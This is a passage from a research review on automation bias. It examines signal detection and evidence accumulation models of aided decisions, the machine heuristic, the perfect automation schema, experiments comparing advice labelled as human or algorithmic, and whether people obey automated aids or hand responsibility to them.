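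Bartlett and McCarley connect this to "sluggish beta", a more general tendency for people in signal detection tasks to adjust their criterion too little when targets become more or less common or when the payoffs change. The cautious response to the aid may therefore come mostly from this tendency and not from anything specific to automation.

A shift in the measured criterion does not prove that people combine advice with evidence in the way the contingent criterion model describes. Any strategy that makes people agree with the aid more often will produce one. For example, a person might reach her own answer and, when the aid disagrees, adopt the aid's answer on a fixed share of occasions, however sure she is of her own. She never moves her criterion, but she will report targets more often when the aid has reported one. Researchers who calculate the criterion measure c separately for each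 kind of advice will therefore find an apparent shift.

Bartlett and McCarley found that both accounts fitted the data equally well. They prefer the account in which people shift their criterion too little, because the other, in which each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate, fitted best when that rate varied evenly from 0 to 100% across participants. They think it unlikely that people have so little in common. That is a reasonable hunch, but users of the same aid can differ a great deal, as the three radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without boxes did. The accounts imply different behavior when the evidence is strong. A person who has shifted her criterion will still overrule the aid when an image is clear, whereas a person who defers at a fixed rate will defer as often on clear images as on unclear ones. The second pattern is close to attribute substitution, so it would be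 worth testing.

Participants also seem to have ignored useful information. In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number with each answer that showed how strong its evidence was. The researchers suggest that people could simply accept the aid's answer when the number is high and otherwise rely on their own. Participants did no better with the number than without it, even when they earned points for correct answers. They may have been saving the effort of reading and remembering it. Bartlett and McCarley later tried other formats in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, but neither odds (such as 39:1) nor percentages helped, according to Tatasciore and colleagues.

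The inefficiency also appears in tasks that don't involve coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that aided performance was closest to the least efficient strategies considered. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended earlier findings of suboptimal use of automated aids to security screening.

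*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people's use of an aid was near the ideal when the aid was close to chance and became highly inefficient as the aid improved. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that tested aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, offers an explanation. It is best to ignore a nearly worthless aid, so someone who makes little use of any aid will look close to ideal when the aid is bad, even if they are no wiser about bad aids than good ones.

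These experiments show that often following wrong advice is not enough to establish over-reliance. Without an estimate of the ideal level of reliance, the same number of errors could reflect too much reliance on the aid or too little. The experiments do not refute automation bias, however. Their aids were often much better than the participants, and the images were ambiguous, so the ideal was to defer to the aid a great deal.

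### When users copy the aid's bias

An ideal user knows how often the aid misses targets and how often it raises false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested what happens when people lack this information. Seventy adults looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Its sensitivity and its 83% accuracy stayed constant, but the researchers changed its criterion between blocks. At one setting it missed 22% of the mines and raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines, while at the other it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 24%.

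Participants who did not know about the change reported mines more readily when the system did, and their measure of bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The measure hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09) for participants who learned the false-alarm rate before each block.

A perfect user would have largely cancelled out the system's bias by trusting its marks less, and its lack of a mark more, when it marked more images. By a rough calculation, someone with a sensitivity of 2 should report a mine on about half of the images at either setting. The uninformed participants' bias instead moved in the same direction as the system's, but less than a quarter as far. They received no feedback during these blocks, so they had little chance to work out the error rates.

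This account can explain bias without assuming that people weigh evidence badly, since they may not know how reliable the aid's marks are. But telling some participants the false-alarm rate did not make them any better at distinguishing mines from other objects. Informed and uninformed participants were both right 81 to 82% of the time with the aid, compared with 84% in their second block without it.

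### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory concerns what people decide, not how long they take. Response times can be informative, because someone who accepts an aid's answer immediately is probably doing something different from someone who accepts it after struggling to decide. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* gives a related reason to analyse speed and accuracy together. If one person is slow and accurate and another is fast but makes more errors, neither measure alone shows who is better at the task.

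*Evidence accumulation models* describe a decision as a race between possible answers. Suppose an air traffic controller must judge whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. One accumulator collects evidence for "conflict" and another for "no conflict". Each begins at a *starting point* and rises at a certain *rate*, and the first to reach its *threshold* determines her answer. Her response time is the time this takes plus the time she needs to read the display and press a key.

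In a simple example, two accumulators each have a threshold of 10 units. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 5 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 2, so if both start from zero, "conflict" wins after two seconds. An aid that wrongly advises "no conflict" could change this outcome in two ways. If the advice gives "no conflict" a head start of 7 units, that answer wins after one and a half seconds. If the advice slows the evidence for "conflict" to 1.6 units a second, "no conflict" wins after five seconds. The controller makes the same commission error in both cases, but the two effects can be distinguished by response time.

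Researchers check the meaning of these parameters by changing the task. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) write in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* that people's thresholds rise when they are told to be accurate rather than fast. If one answer is more often right, or choosing it wrongly is less serious, its threshold falls relative to the other. Clearer evidence raises the rate for the right answer.

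The proposed mechanisms of automation bias should therefore have different observable effects. The table lists plausible effects of each mechanism, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Mechanism | Parameter that should change | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the criterion to the aid's record | Lower threshold for the advised answer, or higher for the other | Faster agreement or slower disagreement |
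| Anchoring, with too little adjustment | Head start for the advised answer | Faster agreement |
| Saving effort by deciding on less evidence | Lower thresholds for both answers | Faster decisions with more errors |
| Looking without taking in | Less difference between the rates for right and wrong answers | More errors without a gain in speed |
| Substituting the aid's answer for the evidence | Higher rate for the advised answer, driven by the advice itself | Fast agreement even when the evidence is against it |
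| Recalling mainly evidence that fits the advice | Higher rate for the advised answer, lower for the other | Slower disagreement |

### Fits to decisions with an aid

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted such a model to the decisions of 24 people, who each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft and had eight seconds per pair. For half of the pairs, participants had an aid that was right 90% of the time, about as often as they were themselves.

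Correct advice raised participants' accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. When the advice was right, correct answers took about as long as they did without the aid. When the advice was wrong and participants overruled it, they took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching pairs without advice.

The delay in correct answers is hard to explain by a head start for the wrong answer. Evidence for the right answer would still accumulate as fast as before. The wrong answer would also win mainly when the right answer was slow to arrive, so the remaining correct answers should have been slightly faster. The fitted model instead supports *inhibition*, in which advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. *Excitation*, in which advice adds directly to the evidence for the answer it recommends, was much weaker, and the thresholds barely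 changed.

Strickland and colleagues regard inhibition as a safe way to use an imperfect aid. Advice that only inhibits the opposing answer can't trigger a decision by itself, so the person still has to gather evidence from the display. But the participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice.

The rules of the experiment may have encouraged this caution. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the reward for a right answer. Participants did not know the exact figure, but the instructions warned them that the penalty was much larger than the reward. The researchers accept that people might behave differently if the penalty were smaller or if the aid performed better than they did.

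*Automated decision aids* (2023) reports a test of the second possibility on the same kind of task, with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but they accumulated evidence directly from the stronger aid's advice, the excitation that had been weak before. Those who did this more also tended to trust the aid more. The pattern in the table for attribute substitution may therefore appear mainly when the aid is better than the person using it, which is also when following it makes most sense.

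Strickland and colleagues found a less clear pattern when they refitted data from an experiment by Boag and others for their 2026 guide. Participants had judged aircraft with and without advice, and in some blocks they also had to remember to give a special response to certain call signs. With this extra task, the data gave strong evidence that advice inhibited the opposite answer. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support an effect and no effect, was 547. Without the extra task it was 1.001, which favours neither. The evidence on excitation slightly favoured no effect in both conditions.

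Removing both effects of advice made the model fit much worse. This is weak evidence that the advice worked through the rates, because the reduced model had no other way for the aid's answer on a particular trial to influence the decision. The worse fit shows only that the advice mattered.

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* applied a similar model to people who agreed or disagreed with clinical advice. Evidence for agreeing built up faster than evidence for disagreeing on trials the researchers classed as congruent, and more slowly on incongruent trials. The rates were the same whether the advice came from an AI or a human. People therefore did not simply accumulate evidence for agreeing whenever they saw advice from a machine.

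### What the fits leave open

Different mechanisms can produce the same results. Someone who reads the advice before looking at the aircraft might start with more evidence for the advised answer, which is mathematically equivalent to having a lower threshold for it. In 2021, Strickland and colleagues tested a model in which thresholds could change with the advice and found no support for it. Such support would have been consistent with both anchoring and an ideal user's change of criterion. Distinguishing between the two requires calculating how large the change should be, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

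*Implications of Visual Attention Phenomena for Models of Preferential Choice* notes that, in a choice between two options, some models with inhibition make exactly the same predictions about choices and decision times as models in which an option must lead the other by a set amount to be chosen. More trials would not distinguish these models.

Even a reliable estimate of how fast evidence builds up would not reveal why it builds up at that rate. After the aid advises "no conflict", evidence for "conflict" might build up slowly because the controller looks less at the aircraft, takes in less of what she sees, or discounts it. Signal detection theory has a similar limitation, because slower build-up for one answer makes that answer rarer, which researchers who ignore response times can mistake for a higher criterion.

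The method also needs many similar decisions from each person. Strickland's participants each saw about 120 wrong recommendations and got feedback whenever they answered incorrectly, so they had practice with an aid they knew to be fallible. An operator who meets the first failure after months of correct advice makes only one such decision, which is too few for any model to estimate a rate and a threshold. For repeated decisions, eye tracking could narrow the possible explanations. If the controller neglects the contrary evidence, the rate should recover on trials where she looks at it for longer. If the rate stays low however long she looks, the problem is in what she takes in or how much she believes it.

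## Belief in the superiority of machines

A controller may discount what her display shows because she thinks the aid knows better. In their authority hypothesis, Mosier and Skitka proposed that automation bias occurs partly because people see the computer as the expert and follow it. But "authority" can mean either expertise or the power to give orders. Patients take a cardiologist's advice because they expect it to be right, while drivers stop when a police officer raises his hand even if they can see that the road is clear. People could defer to a machine for either reason.

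### Accuracy, a general rule, or obedience

Suppose the software circles tissue that looks normal to the radiologist, and she recalls the patient anyway. She may think that the software reads mammograms better than she does. Or she may know nothing about its record and rely on a general rule that machines are accurate and objective. She is obeying the machine only if she is still convinced that the tissue is normal and recalls the patient just because the circle is there.

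Overruling one's own first impression in favor of a machine's answer is not necessarily obedience. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of images and believes that the software is right on 90%, with errors independent of hers. She would then expect the software to be right and herself wrong on 18% of images (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse on 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the software would therefore be right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. If it flags tissue that looks normal to her, she can consider those odds and sincerely conclude that something is probably there.

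Three possible reasons for following an automated aid call for different evidence. If a user follows the aid because she thinks it is more accurate than she is, her estimates of its accuracy and her own should predict when she follows it, and she should follow a colleague with the same record just as often. If she applies a general rule about machines, identical advice should carry more weight when it is labeled as coming from a machine than from a person, especially among people who say they believe the rule. To show obedience, researchers would have to find people who follow the aid's recommendation even though they think, at the moment of decision, that it is probably wrong.

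### Trust in the aid and trust in oneself

Dzindolet and her co-workers proposed in 2001 that people decide whether to rely on an aid by its *perceived utility*, which is how reliable they think the aid is compared with how reliable they think they are. A radiologist who thinks the software is right 90% of the time and that she is right 80% of the time will rely on it. If it is really right only 75% of the time, she will rely on it too much. A colleague who also rates the software at 90% but herself at 95% will tend to ignore it. A measure of trust in the aid alone therefore cannot predict who will show automation bias.

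In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues examined perceived utility with nearly 275 students, who took part in one of three experiments on a visual detection task. Students expected an automated aid to make 14.19 errors in 200 trials (93% correct) and a human aid to make 46.17 (77% correct).

That difference is large, but it is between two aids. Perceived utility depends on how the aid compares with the student herself, and someone who expects another person to make 46 errors may expect to make far fewer herself. The favourable expectation did not last. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) lists the 2002 experiments among those in which people who had seen an algorithm err relied more on human judgment than on the algorithm's. According to a summary of Dzindolet's research in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, people who had used an aid trusted it less even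 when it outperformed them, but they stopped neglecting it once they received continuous feedback on how its performance compared with their own. This fits perceived utility well, because the feedback corrected people's estimates of both the aid's performance and their own.

A face-matching experiment supports the relative measure too. Participants in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* had help from a simulated face recognition system. Those who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more accuracy from it. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the system also made more commission errors than sceptics did, endorsing more of the system's mistakes. But even they were less accurate on average than the system alone, so they probably still relied on it too little. Ability may explain part of the link, since people who are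 bad at matching faces have good reason to trust the system more than themselves.

The flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is harder to explain this way. The students underestimated how reliable the aid was, and they knew that the gauges were always right. A good opinion of the aid could have kept them from looking at the gauges, because it lowers q in the checking rule, but it could not have given a student who had read the gauge a reason to follow the aid instead.

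*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. People can therefore show automation bias without overestimating the machine, as long as they think it is good enough to leave unchecked or better than they are.

### Perfect until it fails

The *perfect automation schema* is the prior belief that automation almost never errs, and that a machine that does err is broken. Researchers proposed it to explain why people start with high trust in an aid and then abandon it. Because people expect their colleagues to make mistakes, one visible error should damage trust in a machine much more than trust in a person.

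The second half of the belief matters because it can make a person lose trust after a single error. Suppose a radiologist thinks that software either works and errs on 1% of images, or is broken and errs on half of them. She gives a 95% chance that hers works, so she expects errors on about 3% of images. After she sees it make one mistake, the chance that it is broken rises from 5% to 72%, and she expects errors on 37% of images. A second radiologist also expects errors on about 3% of images, but she thinks of software as better or worse by degrees, and her estimate rests on the equivalent of 100 earlier images. The same mistake raises her estimate to about 4%, so she still trusts the software.

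In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire with one scale for high expectations of automation and another for all-or-none thinking about it. In two studies, participants filled it in, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust in them. Trust fell more after the aid's errors among people who scored high on all-or-none thinking. High expectations did not predict the fall, and the two scales were only weakly related. Merritt and colleagues suggested that all-or-none thinking alone may best represent the perfect automation schema.

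Gibson, Capiola and colleagues report that answers to items on the same scale of this questionnaire have not agreed well. They wrote a more consistent version, but it predicted trust-related judgments, such as whether people intended to rely on a system, only about as well as the original.

The schema explains automation bias mainly before a person first notices a failure. After that, it predicts that people will rely on the aid too little. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, students who had seen an early failure did make fewer commission errors later. But people who believe that the aid is nearly perfect have little reason to check it, so they are unlikely to catch an error that would weaken that belief.

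### A rule of thumb about machines

The *machine heuristic* is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008 using the example of automated news, writing that if a machine chose a story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025, *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*). In Sundar's model, a cue on the screen, such as a byline naming a computer program, brings the rule to mind, and the reader applies it to the story. This resembles attribute substitution, with "did a machine produce this?" as the easier question.

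Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a scale to measure how strongly people hold the machine heuristic. They collected descriptions of machines from 270 people in an open-ended survey, then tested the resulting items on 448 people and again on 411 others. The final scale has seven items. They also identified six sets of descriptions that contribute to the heuristic: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

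A person who thinks machines are fair but rigid might want one to mark a multiple-choice exam but not to judge an unusual medical case. Objectivity also does not guarantee accuracy, since a coin toss is impartial but useless for diagnosis. Prejudice is a known problem in hiring, so a recruiter who believes machines are unbiased has some reason to accept a program's ranking of job applicants. The same belief gives a radiologist much less reason to trust a program that has circled an area on a mammogram.

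People may agree with the rule on a questionnaire without applying it when they make decisions. To test whether it affects decisions, researchers give people identical advice and vary only the stated source, a machine or a person.

### The same advice under two labels

Some of the early experiments used expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from the knowledge of human experts. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was labelled as coming from a machine and took the form of if–then rules. Logg and colleagues add that participants agreed more with an argument under the machine label, and that this preference persisted after they saw the system err, contrary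 to what the perfect automation schema predicts.

A second experiment suggests that such beliefs may lead people to study advice less closely. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) drew on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people who do not think hard about an argument judge it by surface features such as its source's expertise. Of 71 participants who received wrong advice, 36 agreed with it every time. These 36 reported less mental effort than the other 35, found the cases easier and remembered less. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

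The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment compared people who always agreed with people who sometimes did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who find a flaw in an argument also have more reason to remember it. The design as described compared participants by how they responded, not by whether they thought the adviser was human. It therefore supports a link between agreement and shallow reading, but does not show that the link depends on the adviser being a machine.

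The main modern evidence that people favor advice from machines comes from six experiments by Logg and colleagues. Lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when they estimated something from a picture and when they forecast the popularity of songs. This preference was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

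Those limits matter for automation bias because a radiologist using a diagnostic aid is an expert choosing between the software's reading and her own. People may well rank a machine's judgment above a stranger's but below their own.

### When people prefer the human

In other experiments that labelled advice as coming from a person or a machine, participants favoured the person. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, cited by Logg and colleagues, participants who imagined themselves as patients more often accepted a recommendation for an operation from a doctor than from a computer. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports the largest set of results against a machine advantage.

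The researchers ran three online experiments, each with 300 participants before some exclusions. Participants decided on loan applications, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright, or estimated the share of reactive particles in a chemical container. They saw a recommendation before each of ten decisions. Some believed it came from an AI based on neural networks, some from an established decision support system with fixed rules, and some from an experienced colleague. The researchers told everyone that their source was more than 90% reliable. They had expected people to see the AI as more of an expert than the fixed-rule system, citing 1997 work by Lerch, Prietula and Kulik on trust in expert systems.

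Half of the participants received ten correct recommendations, while for the rest the seventh was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for an unemployed person with large debts. Participants then rated how much they trusted the source and how willing they would be to be assessed by such a source alone. In the chemical task, they instead imagined living near a storage site whose containers the source had assessed.

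| Rating | Colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, loans (0 to 100) | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Trust, X-rays (0 to 100) | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Trust, chemicals (0 to 100) | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Willing to be assessed, loans (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| Willing to be assessed, X-rays (1 to 7) | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Willing to be assessed, chemicals (1 to 7) | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

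Participants trusted the colleague most in every task, and whether the machine was an AI made almost no difference. When they imagined being assessed, the preference reversed, although the advantage over the human was clear only for the decision support system in the X-ray results and only for the AI in the chemical results. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people value expertise and intuition in a colleague, and a lack of personal bias in whoever judges them. That would make sense if the machine heuristic concerns fairness more than accuracy.

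The single mistake also reduced trust and perceived reliability less than the perfect automation schema predicts. In the loan task, participants who had seen it rated their source 83% reliable, compared with 86% for those who had seen only correct recommendations. Trust fell by about four points, which could have been chance. It fell more in the other tasks, but people did not forgive the colleague more readily than the machines in any of the three. Rieger and colleagues speak of an *imperfect* automation schema.

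The trust ratings in the table may be weak evidence about automation bias, so they may not refute the idea that people believe machines are superior. In the loan task, participants reported more trust in the colleague, but they rated all three sources as equally reliable and moved just as far from the recommendation whichever source it came from. People may use "trust" to mean something like goodwill or accountability, which a colleague can have and a program cannot.

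The exclusions are a more serious problem. The researchers removed 77 people, about one in six of those who received the wrong recommendation, because they had followed it exactly and it was impossible to tell whether they had trusted the source too much or had not been paying attention. But these were the people who had made a commission error. If more of them had been advised by a machine than by a colleague, removing them would have hidden the effect that matters most in a study of automation bias.

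The choice of human adviser probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Rieger and colleagues point out that the human in earlier studies was not an expert, while theirs was an experienced colleague. They also gave all three sources the same reliability, which left participants less reason to assume that machines are more accurate. People who know nothing about either adviser can use the machine label to guess at accuracy, but they need it less once they have a reliability figure. On this reading, many people believe that machines are accurate, but treat the belief as a guess that they give up when they have better information.

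A preference for human experts is also compatible with believing that the aid is more accurate than oneself. A novice could trust a senior radiologist more than the software, and still trust the software more than herself. The label experiments compare machines with people as advisers, so they do not test whether users defer to aids that they consider better than themselves.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

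Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, to test whether people follow machines because they think machines are objective. If so, people should accept a machine's advice about anyone. The experiments also tested the researchers' alternative, *selective adherence*, in which decision-makers follow advice when it agrees with their stereotypes and resist it when it does not.

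In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. Participants in the second experiment also followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, but they did so equally when the advice came from a human expert, so this is not evidence of special deference to machines. In the third, 1,345 civil servants also showed no preference for the algorithm, and they were no more likely to follow advice that matched the stereotypes. This experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made the civil servants wary.

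Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used a narrower test of automation bias than the 1996 definition implies. They checked whether people relied more on an algorithm than on a human expert, so the test would not detect bias in people who relied too heavily on both equally.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for selective adherence in hiring. Their 260 participants, most with no recruitment experience, saw eight applicants for each of two jobs. A simulated algorithm scored each applicant, and participants could change the scores. For half the participants, the algorithm gave Turkish applicants 10 points fewer than equally qualified German applicants and never put them in the final selection.

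Participants who saw the biased scores made larger corrections, averaging 11.8 points compared with 9.5 in the other group. They raised one Turkish applicant's score for the manager's job by 4.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 points when the scores were fair, but hardly changed the other's. When asked directly, 54 of the 130 people with the biased algorithm (about 41%) reported a bias in favour of Germans, as did 15 of the 130 with the fair one. Most people with the biased algorithm therefore missed the bias, although they could see the applicants' photos, names and qualifications.

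The evidence for selective adherence is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of participants' corrections for each job. One of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it was weak (−0.156). They interpret it as showing that people with warmer feelings relied less on the algorithm. With six tests, one such result could easily arise by chance. The correlation also appears to include all 260 participants, half of whom had no biased advice to follow. In addition, the size of a correction does not show whether it helped or harmed a Turkish applicant.

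The study's questions about algorithms in general are more directly relevant to the machine heuristic. Among people who saw the biased scores, those who missed the bias rated algorithms as more objective (4.89 out of 7) than those who noticed it (3.74). Faith in the objectivity of machines may have kept them from seeing discrimination. But participants answered these questions after the task, so noticing the bias may have lowered their opinion of algorithms instead. No participant saw the same scores from a human recruiter, whose bias they might have missed just as often.

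### Current AI and a fading label

Recent label experiments mostly concern news and fact-checking. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 participants a short factual claim in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label did not significantly affect how credible, objective, biased or accurate the claim seemed. A difference appeared only in a post hoc analysis, among participants who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic.

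People who endorsed the heuristic also gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy across the whole sample, which included those who had read a human journalist's claim. A belief about machines should not make a human seem more credible, so the questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads. Jung and colleagues suggest that people still recognise the label but no longer let it change their judgment.

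In an experiment with 480 people, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that fact-checks from an AI triggered the machine heuristic more strongly than those from a human, yet participants associated the AI fact-checks with lower quality and had more negative attitudes to them. Something outweighed the heuristic, perhaps a doubt that a program can judge evidence. In an experiment with 291 American adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive form of the heuristic. Because the researchers measured that response instead of controlling it, people who already trusted the fact-checker may also have described it more favorably.

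None of these three experiments gave participants an aid for a decision of their own, so they are at best indirect evidence about automation bias. The clinical decisions modelled in the previous section are more relevant, and in them the source of the advice made no difference to the rates. Together with the Dutch experiments, this makes it doubtful that a machine label alone now increases reliance much. The link Shaw and Nave found between trust in AI and following a wrong chatbot is compatible with this, because a person can think highly of a particular chatbot without believing that machines in general are superior.

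### Is there obedience without belief?

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, participants gave what they believed were electric shocks to another person because an experimenter told them to. Many objected as they did it. Psychologists describe this behaviour as obedience rather than persuasion because the participants had not come to think that the shocks were a good idea. Evidence that people obey an automated aid would likewise have to show them following it while disagreeing with it.

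HealthExec's *Experiments suggest AI implementation without AI education ‘leads to increasing human stupidity’* describes an experiment with 1,500 people by the Polish researcher Michal Klichowski. Participants had to choose which of six fictional people was most likely to be a terrorist. After watching an AI robot pick one of the least likely, 85% made the same choice, while people who had not seen the robot chose more sensibly. Klichowski attributes the copying to people assuming that an AI is wiser than they are, even when its choice makes no sense. That is a misplaced belief in the AI's accuracy rather than obedience. The experiment would be evidence of obedience only if it had found that participants privately suspected someone else.

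In the simulator experiments, students followed most of the wrong directives although they knew that the gauges were more reliable. This could be obedience, since a directive is closer to an order than a circle on an image is, but a student who never looked at the gauge had no contrary judgment to suppress. When Skitka showed people both messages in written scenarios, the general preference for the computer disappeared, whereas a disposition to obey machines should have persisted. The one AutoCAMS student who accepted the wrong diagnosis while aware of all the evidence against it is a better candidate for obedience, but he could not explain his choice.

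The legal experiment by Agudo and colleagues nearly compares a public decision with a private one, because one group gave their own verdicts after confirming or modifying the AI's rating. If many had gone along with the wrong rating against their better judgment, their own verdicts should have been clearly more accurate, but they were not. The comparison therefore shows no sign of obedience, although a wish to stay consistent could have hidden some.

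Obedience to machines therefore has very little support as a separate cause, though researchers have rarely tested it fairly. A better experiment would ask people, just before each decision, how likely the aid is to be wrong, and pay them for accurate estimates. It would then count how often they follow advice they have just rated as more likely wrong than right. Comparing instructions with suggestions would show whether phrasing advice as a command matters, and comparing the aid with a human supervisor would show whether people obey machines more readily than they obey humans.

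Even then, the researchers would have to exclude the employer's influence. If a hospital demands a written reason each time a radiologist overrules the software, she may recall a patient she believes is healthy just to avoid justifying herself, in which case she is obeying the hospital's authority rather than the software's.

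## Handing responsibility to the system

A radiologist who recalls a patient to avoid writing a justification has considered who will be held responsible for the decision. According to Mosier and Skitka's diffusion of responsibility hypothesis, thoughts about responsibility affect how people use an aid even when nobody demands a justification, because people who treat the aid as a teammate may put in less effort, as people do in groups (social loafing).

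People seem ready to accept a program as a partner. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, cite 1996 work by Clifford Nass and others suggesting that it should be enough to tell people they are working with the machine towards a common result and will be evaluated jointly with it. They also cite an experiment in which a robot's presence affected people's performance on simple and complex tasks much as another person's presence did. Neither finding shows that people try less hard when they work with a machine.

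### Feeling responsible, trying hard and taking the blame

People use "handing over responsibility" to describe three different things. A radiologist using software that marks possible tumours may feel, before she opens the images, that finding tumours is partly the software's job. She may search less carefully while she reads the images. If a missed tumour is discovered a year later, she may blame the software for not marking it. That blame comes too late to have caused the error, and she could blame the software even if she had searched as carefully as ever. Studies of whom people blame for an accident therefore provide little evidence about automation bias, unless people become less careful because they expect to be able to shift the blame.

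People's effort also may not match how responsible they feel. A tired radiologist may search badly while feeling fully responsible, and one who thinks of the software as the real reader may still search thoroughly out of habit. To support the hypothesis, researchers have to show that people feel less responsible, that they therefore put in less effort, and that the reduced effort leads to errors.

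Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids, particularly in military systems, may weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. This is a good reason to worry about who answers for a weapon, but it does not by itself explain why people miss an aid's mistakes. An officer who feels little moral responsibility for a strike might still check the target's coordinates carefully.

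### Why a good aid could make effort seem pointless

Dzindolet and colleagues explained the loss of effort with *expectancy-value theory*, which psychologists had already applied to human groups. In this theory, people put effort into a shared task if they think that the result depends on their effort, that a good result will bring them something they value, and that this reward is worth what they give up to get it. If any of these beliefs is missing, they have little reason to try.

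The theory predicts that a better aid will make its user feel dispensable. Suppose the radiologist finds 80% of tumours when she searches carefully, and that her misses are independent of the software's. If the software finds 70% of tumours, her search adds 24 in every 100 (0.8 × 30). If it finds 95%, her search adds only 4, a sixth as many, even though she is as skilled as before.

Research on human teams fits this prediction. In an experiment Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, two people inspected the same chemical products in turn. As Cymek and colleagues describe it, people who inspected second and saw that their partner made almost no mistakes checked less and less often. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

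But the theory is hard to tell apart from the checking rule, under which people also check less when an error is less likely. An inspector who did not feel part of a team would still see little point in rechecking the work of a nearly perfect predecessor. So evidence that people try less hard with a better aid cannot show that they feel less responsible.

The two ideas differ more clearly in how much the result matters to the person. If the radiologist sees a missed tumour as entirely her own failure, she might count it as a loss of 100. If she feels she shares the failure equally with the software, she might count it as 50, so the same search is worth half as much to her even though the software is no more accurate. To test for a loss of responsibility, researchers have to change who seems responsible while keeping the aid's accuracy the same.

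A review by Karau and Williams, which Cymek and colleagues cite, suggests one way to do this. Social loafing is more common when nobody can identify or evaluate each person's contribution. Researchers can therefore vary whether anyone will see what a participant did, without changing how useful the participant's effort is.

### A second person on the crew

People often monitor automation in pairs, so researchers have studied what happens when responsibility can pass to another person. A second person should catch some of what the first one misses. People may also perform better around others, at least on familiar tasks, an effect called *social facilitation*. But Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

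Skitka compared 48 students working alone at the flight simulator with 48 pairs. The experimenters randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experimenters told both members they were responsible for monitoring.

The pairs did not differ significantly from the students working alone on either type of error. Across all the crews, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each.

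Two people who were each as attentive as a person working alone should have missed fewer events. If a student working alone misses 31% of the unannounced events, the average for the whole experiment, then two students who watch just as well and miss events independently would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment should have detected an improvement that large. For a pair to miss 31%, each member would have to miss about 56%.

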